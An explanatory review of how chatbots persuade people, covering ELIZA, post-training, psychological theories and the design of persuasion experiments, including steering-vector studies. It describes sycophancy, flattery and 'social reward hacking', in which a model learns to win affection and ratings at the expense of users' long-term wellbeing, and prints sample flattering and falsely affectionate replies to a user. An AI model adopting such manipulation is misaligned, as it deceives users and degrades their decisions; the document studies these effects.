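# How conversational AI persuades the people it talks to

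## What persuasion by a conversational system means

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a computer program that people talk with in ordinary language, by typing or speaking. Most current chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece after training on vast amounts of human writing. People ask them for recipes, code, medical explanations and advice about their marriages, and some talk to them for company. Any of these conversations can involve persuasion, which means changing a person's attitudes, beliefs or actions through communication.

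Much of the worry about persuasive chatbots concerns their manner. They are friendly, many keep a record of past chats, and some produce declarations of love. This friendliness might itself persuade users during a conversation. Or it could leave their opinions unchanged in any single conversation, and matter only because they come back the next day more attached and more willing to confide. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary and a rough idea of how a chatbot comes to sound friendly.

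### From ELIZA to language models

Most histories of the chatbot begin with the program that Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put the pieces into a stock reply. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matched a template built on "you" and "me", and the program replied "What makes you think I hate you". In the best-known script, the program played a psychotherapist, because a therapist can claim to know almost nothing. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking, and that assumption makes the patient feel understood. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time. According to his 1967 account, reproduced in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024), she knew that she was talking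 to a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. The project has not been able to identify her, so his word is the only evidence for the story. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended the program as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret machines, not as a chatbot, but that hardly anyone used it for that research.

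Later programs were built mainly for either tasks or companionship. Siri and Alexa set reminders and answered questions. Microsoft designed XiaoIce (2014) for long, emotionally engaging dialogue, and companionship was the main purpose of Replika (2017), as *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) recounts. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and language models soon powered both kinds of product.

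### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

A chatbot's replies come from a trained model rather than a script written by its developers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. The text includes novels, interviews and forum arguments, so the model must learn how people talk to predict it well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, affectionate language from a chatbot needs no special explanation, because human writing is full of people who say they missed each other, and a devoted companion is one of the characters the model can simulate.

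The later stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves in conversation. In one common method, people see several replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the chat model until its replies score well. This procedure does not distinguish between replies people prefer because they are right and replies people prefer because they are pleasant. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) links the method to false confidence, excessive positive feedback and sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts support. It cites earlier work in which larger models were more likely to go along with a user's wrong answer, even in arithmetic.

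Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, also point out that developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while users may keep talking to them for months. Training can therefore favor a trait that makes a good first impression, whatever its later effects. The same team tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, which means behaving as a friend or partner would. Scores rose by almost a point a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Another language model did the scoring, so the trend reflects how that model applied a rubric rather than what users noticed, but a rise of that size is hard to attribute to noise.

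Kirk's team also showed that a developer can adjust a model's friendliness without rebuilding the rest of the system. They found a direction in the internal activations of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking. By adding or subtracting it in different amounts, they made five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to intensely companionable, with little loss of coherence.

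The company that puts a model into a product, called the operator, can shape the model's behavior more easily than through training. It writes instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. These can give the chatbot a name and a temperament, rule out certain subjects, or tell it to recommend a product. The same model can therefore staff a bank's help desk or play a flirtatious fictional character. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, though users can override many of the defaults. If a chatbot suddenly seems to favor a certain insurance policy, the user cannot tell from the conversation alone whether this comes from training, the operator's instructions or something the user typed earlier.

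The last element is memory. The service usually stores past chats, or a summary of them, and gives the model the relevant parts with each new message. The model itself does not change during the conversation. A question about how the user's mother's operation went last week may require only one line of stored text, but it looks to the user as if someone has been thinking about them.

### Assistants and companion apps

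A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, helps people get things done. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a friend, a partner or a character to talk to. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes companions as chatbots designed to form social and emotional relationships, and cites earlier studies showing that some Replika users feel a need to look after the AI in return. A company that sells companionship has a commercial reason to want its chatbot to declare affection, which would be odd in a coding assistant.

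Companion apps and general-purpose systems are designed and marketed differently, but people use both for emotional support. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults, a third said they had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of those users, 5% had turned to a purpose-built companion and 68% to a general-purpose system. A study or safeguard limited to companion apps would therefore miss most of the emotional use.

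### The same advice given three ways

Suppose Daniel heats his home on a variable tariff and asks a chatbot whether to switch to a fixed one. A belief is something he takes to be true, such as that prices will rise this winter. An attitude is how far he favours something, which a researcher might measure by asking him to rate the fixed tariff from 0 to 100. His behaviour is whether he signs the contract. One can change without the others. Daniel may become convinced that prices will rise and still dislike being locked in, or he may warm to the fixed tariff and never fill in the form. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports an average shift of roughly ten points in a very large political experiment. A shift of that size could move Daniel's rating from 45 to 55, but he might still not sign.

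Suppose the chatbot recommends the fixed tariff. It might give him a reason: "The fixed deal would cost you £126 a month. You'd save money if prices rose by more than 5%, and the regulator expects 8%." It might flatter him: "You've obviously thought about this harder than most people. Someone as sharp as you can see that fixing is the right move." Or it might appeal to affection: "I keep thinking about you in that cold flat. It would mean so much to me if you fixed the rate."

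The recommendation is the same in each reply. When the reply cites the regulator's forecast, Daniel can look it up, redo the sum and decide that he would rather gamble. The flattering reply gives him nothing to check and lets him think well of himself if he agrees. The affectionate reply makes refusing feel unkind. It also contains a claim that is almost certainly false, since an ordinary chat model computes nothing about Daniel between his messages.

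Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. Writers disagree about whether it is a kind of persuasion. Simon reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can examine and reject, which excludes manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include both rational persuasion and manipulation but not coercion (threats and force). The broad sense is more useful for reading experiments, because a researcher who finds that Daniel's rating has moved does not yet know whether rational persuasion or manipulation moved it, and needs a word that covers both.

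Definitions of manipulation usually mention intention, but people disagree about whether language models have intentions. El-Sayed's team avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs instead of manipulative agents, so their definition doesn't require the model to intend anything. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change what users believe, prefer or do, if it works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to degrade the quality of users' decisions.

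Philosophers have not settled the matter for human beings either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. If manipulation is trickery, the false claim to have been thinking about Daniel counts, but plain charm is harder to classify because it need not involve a falsehood. If it is pressure, making him feel unkind counts, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with the flattery. Not every emotional appeal is manipulative, since a graphic picture of what smoking does to the lungs frightens people, and arguably it should. One proposal in the encyclopedia, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, fits chatbots well. He holds that manipulators are negligent, in that they use whatever influences people without caring whether it shows them any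 reasons. Training a system purely on approval looks a lot like that, though the negligence would be the developer's.

In practice, rational persuasion and manipulation can occur in the same conversation. El-Sayed's team give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and shames a client's body in the same session. A chatbot could also express sympathy for Daniel's miserable winter and then lay out the £126 calculation in full. That reply would be both warm and rational, so we can't tell from tone alone whether a message is manipulative.

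### Personal, warm, affectionate

People often call a chatbot "personal" and mean several things at once. Tailoring means fitting a message to what the system has on record about the user: "You use most of your gas in January, and you've set aside £130 a month." A bank could send that sentence, and it has no warmth in it. Warmth means showing friendliness, care and good will. "I'm sorry, that sounds stressful" is warm, but a chatbot could send it to anybody. A claim of affection, such as "I care about you" or "I missed you," goes further and describes the system's own supposed feelings and its bond with the user.

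El-Sayed and colleagues treat personalization and rapport as separate mechanisms and judge them differently. They see little inherent harm in personalization, since offering people the reasons that apply to them is part of arguing well. But it can make manipulation more effective, for instance when a system aims frightening messages at an anxious person. They worry more about rapport, which they associate with politeness, praise, mirroring and statements about the relationship. Rapport makes people receptive to both good arguments and manipulation.

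Some experiments vary several features of a system at once. Kirk and colleagues, for example, raised and lowered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of being invested in the user together, so any effect cannot be credited to the claims of affection in particular. They varied memory separately, by giving only some participants a model with access to their earlier chats, so the effect of that kind of tailoring can be tested on its own.

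### Why affection can influence without being felt

El-Sayed's team state that AI systems cannot have emotions or form bonds with people, and conclude that rapport with a chatbot always carries a risk of deception. Others think it is an open question whether machines can feel. This disagreement hardly matters for explaining how chatbots influence people, because users respond to the text on the screen and how they interpret it.

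A case from medical ethics, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why. A doctor lets a patient know that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. He is not convinced that he needs it, but he takes it, partly because agreeing seems likely to improve their relationship. That motive is the same whether her distress is real or faked, and it has nothing to do with the drug. Her sincerity still matters ethically, because faking distress adds a lie to the pressure. Similarly, a chatbot that really did care about Daniel could still push him to sign a contract for a reason unrelated to heating bills.

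A user can react this way while knowing that he is talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. Shrager argues that such reactions are normal, because people constantly assign meaning to whatever they experience, and a program that produces the right words triggers the same process. That explains why someone might feel understood by a machine, or feel a twinge at disappointing it. ELIZA doesn't show whether people then change their minds. The secretary wanted privacy to talk to the program, but it had no advice to give her.

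## Theories of why a warm and personal partner might persuade

Most of the theories that researchers apply to persuasive chatbots are older than language models. Psychologists developed them to explain advertisements, first impressions, friendships and addictions. Each gives a different reason why a chatbot might be more persuasive when it is nice to someone, and each makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

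### Careful and superficial thinking

The usual starting point is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. "Elaboration" means how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. People want correct attitudes but have limited time and energy, so how much they think depends on their motivation (whether the issue affects them) and their ability (whether they understand it and can concentrate). When both are high, people take the central route, weighing the arguments and forming an attitude from the thoughts they have as they do so. When either is low, they take the peripheral route, relying on simple cues such as an attractive or expert source. Most real cases lie somewhere between the two.

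In this model, a chatbot's warmth is normally a cue. If Daniel is tired and tariffs bore him, a friendly tone could make him more likely to agree. If the bill worries him and he understands it, the tone should matter less and the £126 calculation more. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the peripheral route fade sooner, are more easily changed by counterarguments and predict behaviour less well.

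*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) tested the idea on 160 undergraduates, who read a booklet of advertisements, including one for a fictitious razor. Half expected to choose a razor to take home, and the other half expected to choose a different kind of product. The razor advertisement gave either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Argument quality had more effect on the students who expected to choose a razor, and the celebrities had more effect on the others.

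In an earlier experiment with shampoo, the endorsers' looks mattered equally whether or not the product was relevant to the reader, which did not fit the two-route model of persuasion. The researchers suggested afterwards that attractive hair had served as evidence for the shampoo. That is plausible, but it shows how easily the model can be reconciled with a result that seems to contradict it. Under the model, the same feature can act as an argument, as a cue, or as an influence on how people think, so researchers have to decide in advance which role warmth plays. If warmth is only a cue, its effect should shrink when the topic matters more to the person. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) lists as future work an experiment that would push people towards one route or the other.

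Tailoring works differently in this model. A message about Daniel's own gas use makes the topic more relevant to him, so he should think harder about it, which helps a strong argument and hurts a weak one.

### Warmth and competence

According to the stereotype content model, people judge each other on warmth and competence. *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007) defines warmth as what someone seems to intend and competence as the ability to carry it out. People judge warmth first, and they can form a fairly stable impression of a face's trustworthiness after seeing it for a tenth of a second. They can also rate someone high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, Americans tend to see older people as warm but not competent and respond with pity, which does not give them a reason to follow someone's advice on a subject such as money.

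Friendliness may not persuade people much. According to the same review, people discount warm behaviour because anyone can be nice when it suits them, but they take an unkind act as a sign of character. A user who knows that a company designed the chatbot to be pleasant has even more reason to discount its warmth.

Warmth should therefore help mainly when the chatbot also seems competent. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 58 people talk with a chatbot instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence. Trust rose by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale between the least and most competent versions, but by only 0.6 between the least and most warm, with almost all of that gain coming between minimal and medium warmth. The researchers found no sign that warmth helped a competent chatbot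 more than an incompetent one, though a sample this small could miss a modest difference. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed, while competence had no detectable effect on this. The researchers measured impressions rather than persuasion, so the experiment tests only the first half of the theory.

### Liking, favours and confidences

People also tend to go along with those they like. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people took advice more readily from someone they felt close to or resembled. Reciprocity, the habit of returning favours, could add to this. If a chatbot has patiently helped someone with forms for an hour, they may feel ungrateful turning down its one suggestion.

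Mutual self-disclosure works gradually. One person confides something, the other confides something similarly personal, and both feel closer. A chatbot can start this exchange with an invented disclosure ("I get anxious about money too"), and it can also use what the user reveals in return to tailor its next argument.

An experiment could separate the effect of closeness from the effect of information by giving an unfamiliar chatbot all the facts that Daniel disclosed to the first one and having it make the same recommendation. People feel liking and obligation toward a particular partner, so if those feelings persuade, the unfamiliar chatbot should do worse. If it does equally well, closeness added nothing beyond the information.

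### Treating computers socially

These theories assume that people respond to machines as they do to human partners. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in the 1990s that they do, in a theory now called "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned their favours, and concludes that people apply social rules to computers without thinking. According to Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, for this to happen the machine must produce social cues, such as greetings or jokes, and must seem to be a source of communication rather than a channel for someone else's. These conditions would explain why people in Britain can spend almost five hours a day on their phones without regarding the phone as a partner.

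Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank twelve items for surviving in a desert, exchange information with a computer that disagreed with them, and rank the items again. They told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. Students who expected a shared evaluation moved their rankings closer to the computer's and rated its information as better and friendlier. Calling the student and computer "the blue team" had no effect on its own. The computer's text was identical for everyone, so its tone can't explain the difference between the groups, but a researcher who only correlated perceived friendliness with conformity might easily have credited the tone.

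The theory may be out of date. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study behind it and found that people no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. She suggests that the effect may occur only with new kinds of technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts, but does not show, that the effect holds for chatbots, which are still new and give richer social cues. If Heyselaar is right, social responses to chatbots should weaken as people get used to them.

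### One-sided relationships

A parasocial relationship is one-sided, like a viewer's bond with a television presenter who doesn't know them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They say people in close relationships perceive that each party's behaviour affects the other, that neither could be replaced, and that past encounters shape later ones. Unlike the presenter, a chatbot replies to the user, and one with memory can give the impression of all three.

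This is mainly a theory of attachment, a bond that shows in distress at separation, a wish to return and a sense of being understood. Attachment would then lead to persuasion if it made users more willing to take advice. If the theory is right, wiping the AI's memory or replacing it with an equally warm stranger should upset users and weaken the bond. If users carry on as before, they were enjoying the warmth but were not attached to that particular AI.

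### Liking and wanting

Psychologists also distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but they can separate with repeated exposure, as when a gambler keeps playing after it has stopped being fun. The theory predicts that people's enjoyment of an affectionate chatbot can fall over several weeks while their wish to return grows. If both fell or both rose, the theory would not explain the attachment. Kirk and colleagues report that liking and wanting diverged in this way in their steering-vector trial.

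Wanting to talk to the system matters for persuasion because a user who returns every evening gives it many more chances to persuade them. The wanting itself doesn't change anyone's opinion of, for example, fixed tariffs.

### How training for approval could produce affection

The theories so far concern the user. A separate argument explains how a chatbot might become affectionate without anyone deciding that it should. It begins with reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by a route its designers did not want, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe a social version. An AI engages in "social reward hacking" if it uses social and relational cues to shape what users want and perceive, in a way that brings short-term rewards (longer conversations, say, or better ratings) at the expense of their long-term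 well-being. The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers adjust models towards whatever earns short-term approval.
2. Friendly and flattering replies earn more approval than their content deserves.
3. Training can find such replies, and then reinforces them whether or not the developer wanted them.
4. What people approve of in the moment can differ from what they would approve of after long use.

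If the first three hold, a model may learn to win affection, and the fourth explains why that could be bad for users. The loop can also reinforce itself, because a user who has grown fond of a chatbot may rate the same answer more generously. For fondness to lead to persuasion, it must also make people more willing to take advice, and Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues support that premise with research on human advisers.

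The first premise describes common practice, though a developer can also penalise flattery or collect ratings after weeks of use. Sycophancy is the best evidence for the third premise. The steering-vector trial supports the second and fourth. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions steered the other way. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues found no matching difference in how helpful the versions seemed.

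But participants in the trial liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, and the most intense ones put them off, so training on approval alone should produce a model that stops well short of declaring love. Extreme devotion in a companion app is more likely to come from its design. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote the head of Replika asking how anyone could not fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. A developer could test the argument directly by training two copies of a model, one on ratings of single replies and one on ratings that users give after a month. If the argument is right, the first copy should be more relationship-seeking.

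### Why warmth can raise trust without raising persuasion

Warmth can raise people's trust in a chatbot without making it more persuasive, even if people who trust a chatbot more are also more persuaded by it. People often overlook this when they argue that warmth must raise persuasion because it raises trust.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to a neutral or a warm version of the tariff chatbot, with identical arguments, and gets these averages:

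| | Neutral version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Movement towards the fixed tariff, in points out of 100 | 10 | 7 |

Suppose also that within each group, people with one more point of trust moved 4 points further. Trust is a mediator if warmth changes trust and that change moves the attitude. Warmth added half a point of trust, so this path adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. If it were the only path, the warm group would have moved 12 points. It moved only 7, so warmth must have reduced the movement by 5 points in some other way, perhaps because the praise sounded like a sales pitch. The total effect of warmth is 2 − 5 = −3 points.

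Even the 2 points are doubtful, because the researcher randomised warmth but not trust. People who already like technology may both trust the chatbot more and agree with it more. If so, raising someone's trust by a point might move their opinion by 1 point rather than 4.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured how far an AI assistant lowered 407 people's confidence in a panel of experts by arguing against it. People who trusted the assistant's competence more tended to lose more confidence in the panel, while those with more emotional trust, roughly a feeling of comfort with the assistant, tended to lose less. Warmth did not detectably change either kind of trust, so its estimated effect through trust was close to zero. Yet among assistants that did not tailor their explanations, the warm one lowered confidence in the panel by about 7 points less than the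 neutral one.

The researchers measured trust after people had made up their minds, so their trust may partly be a result of persuasion. Participants also rated the neutral assistants as fairly warm already, which fits the levelling-off that Kadambi's team saw. The direction of the effect can also change with the task. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne found that a warm style made people agree more with a chatbot's wrong answers.

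### The rival account

Chatbots may persuade because they quickly produce many relevant arguments, and tone may hardly matter. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that models relied mostly on logic and evidence, while people relied more on emotion, social testimony and pressure to conform. Compliments were the only technique that both used at similar rates. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise suggests that models may be stronger on the central route to persuasion and people on the peripheral one.

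Neither work shows what changed people's minds, because counting the techniques in a text doesn't measure their effect. Experiments that vary the amount of information in a message test this more directly, and Yazan and colleagues cite one in which denser arguments persuaded more. If people argue back less against a machine than against a person, that would add to AI's advantage.

This account predicts that changing the tone while keeping the arguments fixed should not change attitudes, and that removing the facts while keeping the warmth should eliminate most of the effect. It does not require people to think carefully about the arguments, though. Petty and Cacioppo count the number of arguments among the peripheral cues, so Daniel might see twelve bullet points and agree without reading them. Replacing half of them with weak ones would make the list less persuasive to a careful reader,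 but not to someone who only notices how many there are.

The rival account could be entirely right about a single conversation without settling whether Daniel comes back tomorrow. The table compares the theories on attitudes, attachment and reliance (following a system's advice in an actual decision). Some entries extend a theory to outcomes its originators did not discuss.

| Theory | Attitudes | Reliance | Attachment |
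|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration likelihood model | Warmth sways people who are not thinking hard, and the change fades | Little lasting effect from warmth alone | No prediction |
| Stereotype content model | Warmth helps mainly alongside competence | Depends on seeming able as well as well-meaning | Warmth makes the system likeable |
| Liking, reciprocity and self-disclosure | A familiar partner beats a stranger with the same arguments | Users follow advice partly to return a favour | Grows as confidences accumulate |
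| Computers as social actors | Human rules of influence apply while the technology is new | Rises when users share the machine's fate | Possible, but weaker as novelty fades |
| Parasocial relationships | Little effect at first, more once a bond forms | Rises with the bond | Depends on continuity and on the partner being hard to replace |
| Liking and wanting | No direct effect | No direct effect | The wish to return outlasts the enjoyment |
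| Training for approval | Flattery and agreement reinforce existing views | Rises if fondness makes users take advice | Rises as a by-product of training |
| Supply of arguments | Depends on the arguments, hardly on tone | Follows the arguments | No prediction |

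## How persuasion by a language model is measured

Each prediction in that table compares what people think or do after talking to a chatbot with what they would have thought or done without that conversation. Researchers can't observe the second outcome, so they estimate it from other people who had a different conversation.

### A standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, used a procedure that several later studies share. The volunteers, all British adults, passed a short writing test and read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI. Each received a random political issue, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. The software then randomly assigned them either to a chatbot instructed to argue for the position or to a control group.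 Conversations lasted two to ten turns, with one message from each side per turn. People could leave after the second turn and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, both groups rated their agreement again. In one of the three studies, the researchers asked for a third rating a month later to see how much of the change had lasted.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured, such as stubbornness. Any difference between them afterward comes from the conversation or from chance. What the difference means depends on what the control group did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used an active control, in which people chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. If chatting with an AI makes people more agreeable in general,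 the effect occurs in both groups and cancels out. An active control doesn't cancel the effect of spending a quarter of an hour thinking about the issue, since only the treatment group does that.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a tougher comparison, with a control group that read cards favouring one side. The treatment effect is therefore how much more the chatbot persuaded people than the cards did, so a chatbot could persuade people and still show no effect.

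### From ratings to a treatment effect

To compare AI with several kinds of human persuader, Hackenburg and Wagner's team fitted this regression, written here in the notation of their statistical software:

`post ~ pre + issue + group + attempt + (1 | persuader) + (1 | persuadee)`

The tilde means "is predicted from", and the software estimates a weight for each term on the right.

- `post` is the rating after the conversation and `pre` is the rating before it.
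- `issue` gives each of the ten policy questions its own level, because people end up agreeing with some positions more than others whatever anyone says to them.
- `group` is the kind of conversation: with an AI, with one of the human groups, or the control chat. The control chat is the reference point, so the weight for "AI" is the AI's treatment effect.
- `attempt` counts the conversations that the persuadee had already had in the study, in case people respond differently with practice.
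- `(1 | persuader)` and `(1 | persuadee)` let each individual sit somewhat above or below the average. Without them, the model would treat twenty conversations with one gifted debater as twenty independent pieces of evidence about debaters, and would report too much certainty.

In a simplified, invented example, eight people rate the statement "Households should fix their energy tariff this winter". Four then talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and the other four talk with one about recipes. There is only one issue, and each person has one conversation, so only `pre` and `group` matter in the calculation.

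| Person | Conversation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tariffs | 20 | 37 |
| B | Tariffs | 40 | 47 |
| C | Tariffs | 60 | 63 |
| D | Tariffs | 80 | 85 |
| E | Recipes | 10 | 14 |
| F | Recipes | 30 | 38 |
| G | Recipes | 50 | 42 |
| H | Recipes | 70 | 66 |

The tariff group's average rose from 50 to 58, while the recipe group's stayed at 40. The final ratings differ by 58 − 40 = 18 points, partly because the tariff group happened to start 10 points higher. The regression estimates how much of that initial difference remains at the end. Within each group, people who began 10 points higher finished about 8 points higher, so the weight on `pre` is 0.8. The initial difference therefore accounts for 0.8 × 10 = 8 of the 18 points, and the treatment effect is the remaining 10.

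The width of the confidence interval depends on how far the model's predictions are from people's actual ratings. The model predicts 34 for A, who answered 37, a miss of 3. The squares of all eight misses add up to 116. Dividing by 5 (eight people minus the three quantities estimated) and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 4.8 points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the treatment effect, is 4.8 × √(1/4 + 1/4 + 10²/4000) = 3.5. The two quarters come from having four people in each group. The last fraction adds uncertainty because the groups started unequal, and it is the squared head start divided by the spread of the starting ratings within the groups. For a sample this small, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 1 to 19 points. With 800 people and the same scatter, it would run from 9.3 to 10.7. Real ratings scatter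 much more than these, so the studies need thousands of people.

Researchers report treatment effects in several units, and the choice can make the same result look small or large. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one conversation about a universal basic income in three ways. The conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the typical distance of people's answers from the average), or 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about an eighth of the scale's range. When the researchers recoded one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. Akbulut and colleagues instead count people who cross the midpoint, so moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flipped belief but moving from 10 to 45 doesn't.

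### Choices that change what a result means

Unlike a persuasive message, which is the same for every reader, a conversation depends partly on what the person being persuaded types. In the "levers" experiments, conversations shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than 200-word messages written by the same models. A seven-turn conversation also takes longer and usually contains more text, so this result doesn't prove that answering people's objections caused the larger shift.

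Comparing friendly conversations with less friendly ones doesn't by itself show whether a chatbot's warmth persuades people. If the chatbot is friendlier to friendly users, and friendly users are easier to persuade, friendly conversations will show more persuasion even if the friendliness has no effect. Referees raised this objection in their published reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign in which polite and factual conversations were associated with larger shifts in participants' views. One referee objected that observing which strategies the AI used shows only a correlation. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that the researchers had told the models to be respectful and factual. An experiment would need to assign politeness at random to test whether it persuades.

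Whether AI is found to persuade better than people depends on which people it is compared with and the conditions they work under. Hackenburg and Wagner's team recruited random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers, and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. The team disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could send text written by an AI. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. To separate the quality of the arguments from their quantity, the researchers added a version of the AI that wrote at a human length and speed. All the human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the study doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a friend, which is the relevant comparison for a companion app.

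Researchers must also decide whether to measure attitudes or actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action with real petitions. Participants who said they were willing to sign had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates, and the study counted only those who completed these steps. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that drew the most signatures, so researchers cannot use an attitude scale in place of a measure of behaviour. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) also tested whether people valued the product they had chosen, by letting them keep it or take a dollar instead. About 35% kept it in the baseline condition, so persuasion could either raise or lower the figure.

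The last choice is how much the persuadee knows. In the study of expert persuaders, nobody learned whether their partner was a human or an AI. The researchers didn't ask people to guess, either, because most took part several times and the question might have affected their later conversations. Telling people that they are talking to an AI is different from telling them that it is meant to change their mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested these separately by dividing 1,500 people into a control group, a group that saw an "AI-generated" label and a banner, and a group that learned the chatbot was meant to persuade them.

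### Making a chatbot warmer on purpose

The easiest way to vary a model's warmth is to instruct it to "be warm and supportive" with one group and "be neutral and professional" with another. This works with any commercial model, but models follow such instructions unevenly and users can override them. When Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation ("act more like a tool"), models that relied on instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

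Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the desired style, so the style no longer depends on an instruction. But the training can also change other things. In the "levers" experiments, fine-tuning on 9,000 successful persuasive dialogues was meant to make models more persuasive. It had no detectable effect on persuasion but made their claims more accurate. Fine-tuning a model for warmth could likewise change it in ways the researcher didn't intend.

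As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researcher adds to the activations at one layer while the model is running, without changing the trained weights. If *h* is the original list, *v* the steering vector and λ (lambda) a number the researcher chooses, the model continues with *h* + λ*v*. In the five versions of Llama that Kirk's team made, λ ranged from −1 for the coldest to +1 for the most companionable, and zero left the model unchanged.

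To find *v*, Kirk's team collected nearly 16,000 training examples, each containing a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same prompt. The training procedure adjusted *v* until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and relationship-avoiding replies less probable, and subtracting it did the reverse. The team trained 32 candidate vectors at different layers of two models and kept the one that best balanced changing the model's manner steeply with keeping its replies coherent.

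The main advantage of steering is fine control over how relationship-seeking the model is. Raising the steering strength, λ, by one unit increased relationship-seeking by 2.4 points out of 10, while an equivalent step in the wording of instructions increased it by 0.8 points in GPT-4o and 1.8 in Claude. When simulated users asked the steered models to change their manner, the models' scores also moved by less than a quarter of a point. But Kirk's team ran that test at λ = ±1.5, and the trials with real people used at most ±1, so the models in those trials may have changed more readily when asked.

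Researchers using any method need a manipulation check, which tests whether the treatment changed what it was meant to change and nothing else. Without one, a finding that warmth has no effect might only mean that participants didn't notice the warmth. Kirk's team had 297 people rate conversations on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and separately for clarity and grammar. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, while coherence hardly changed.

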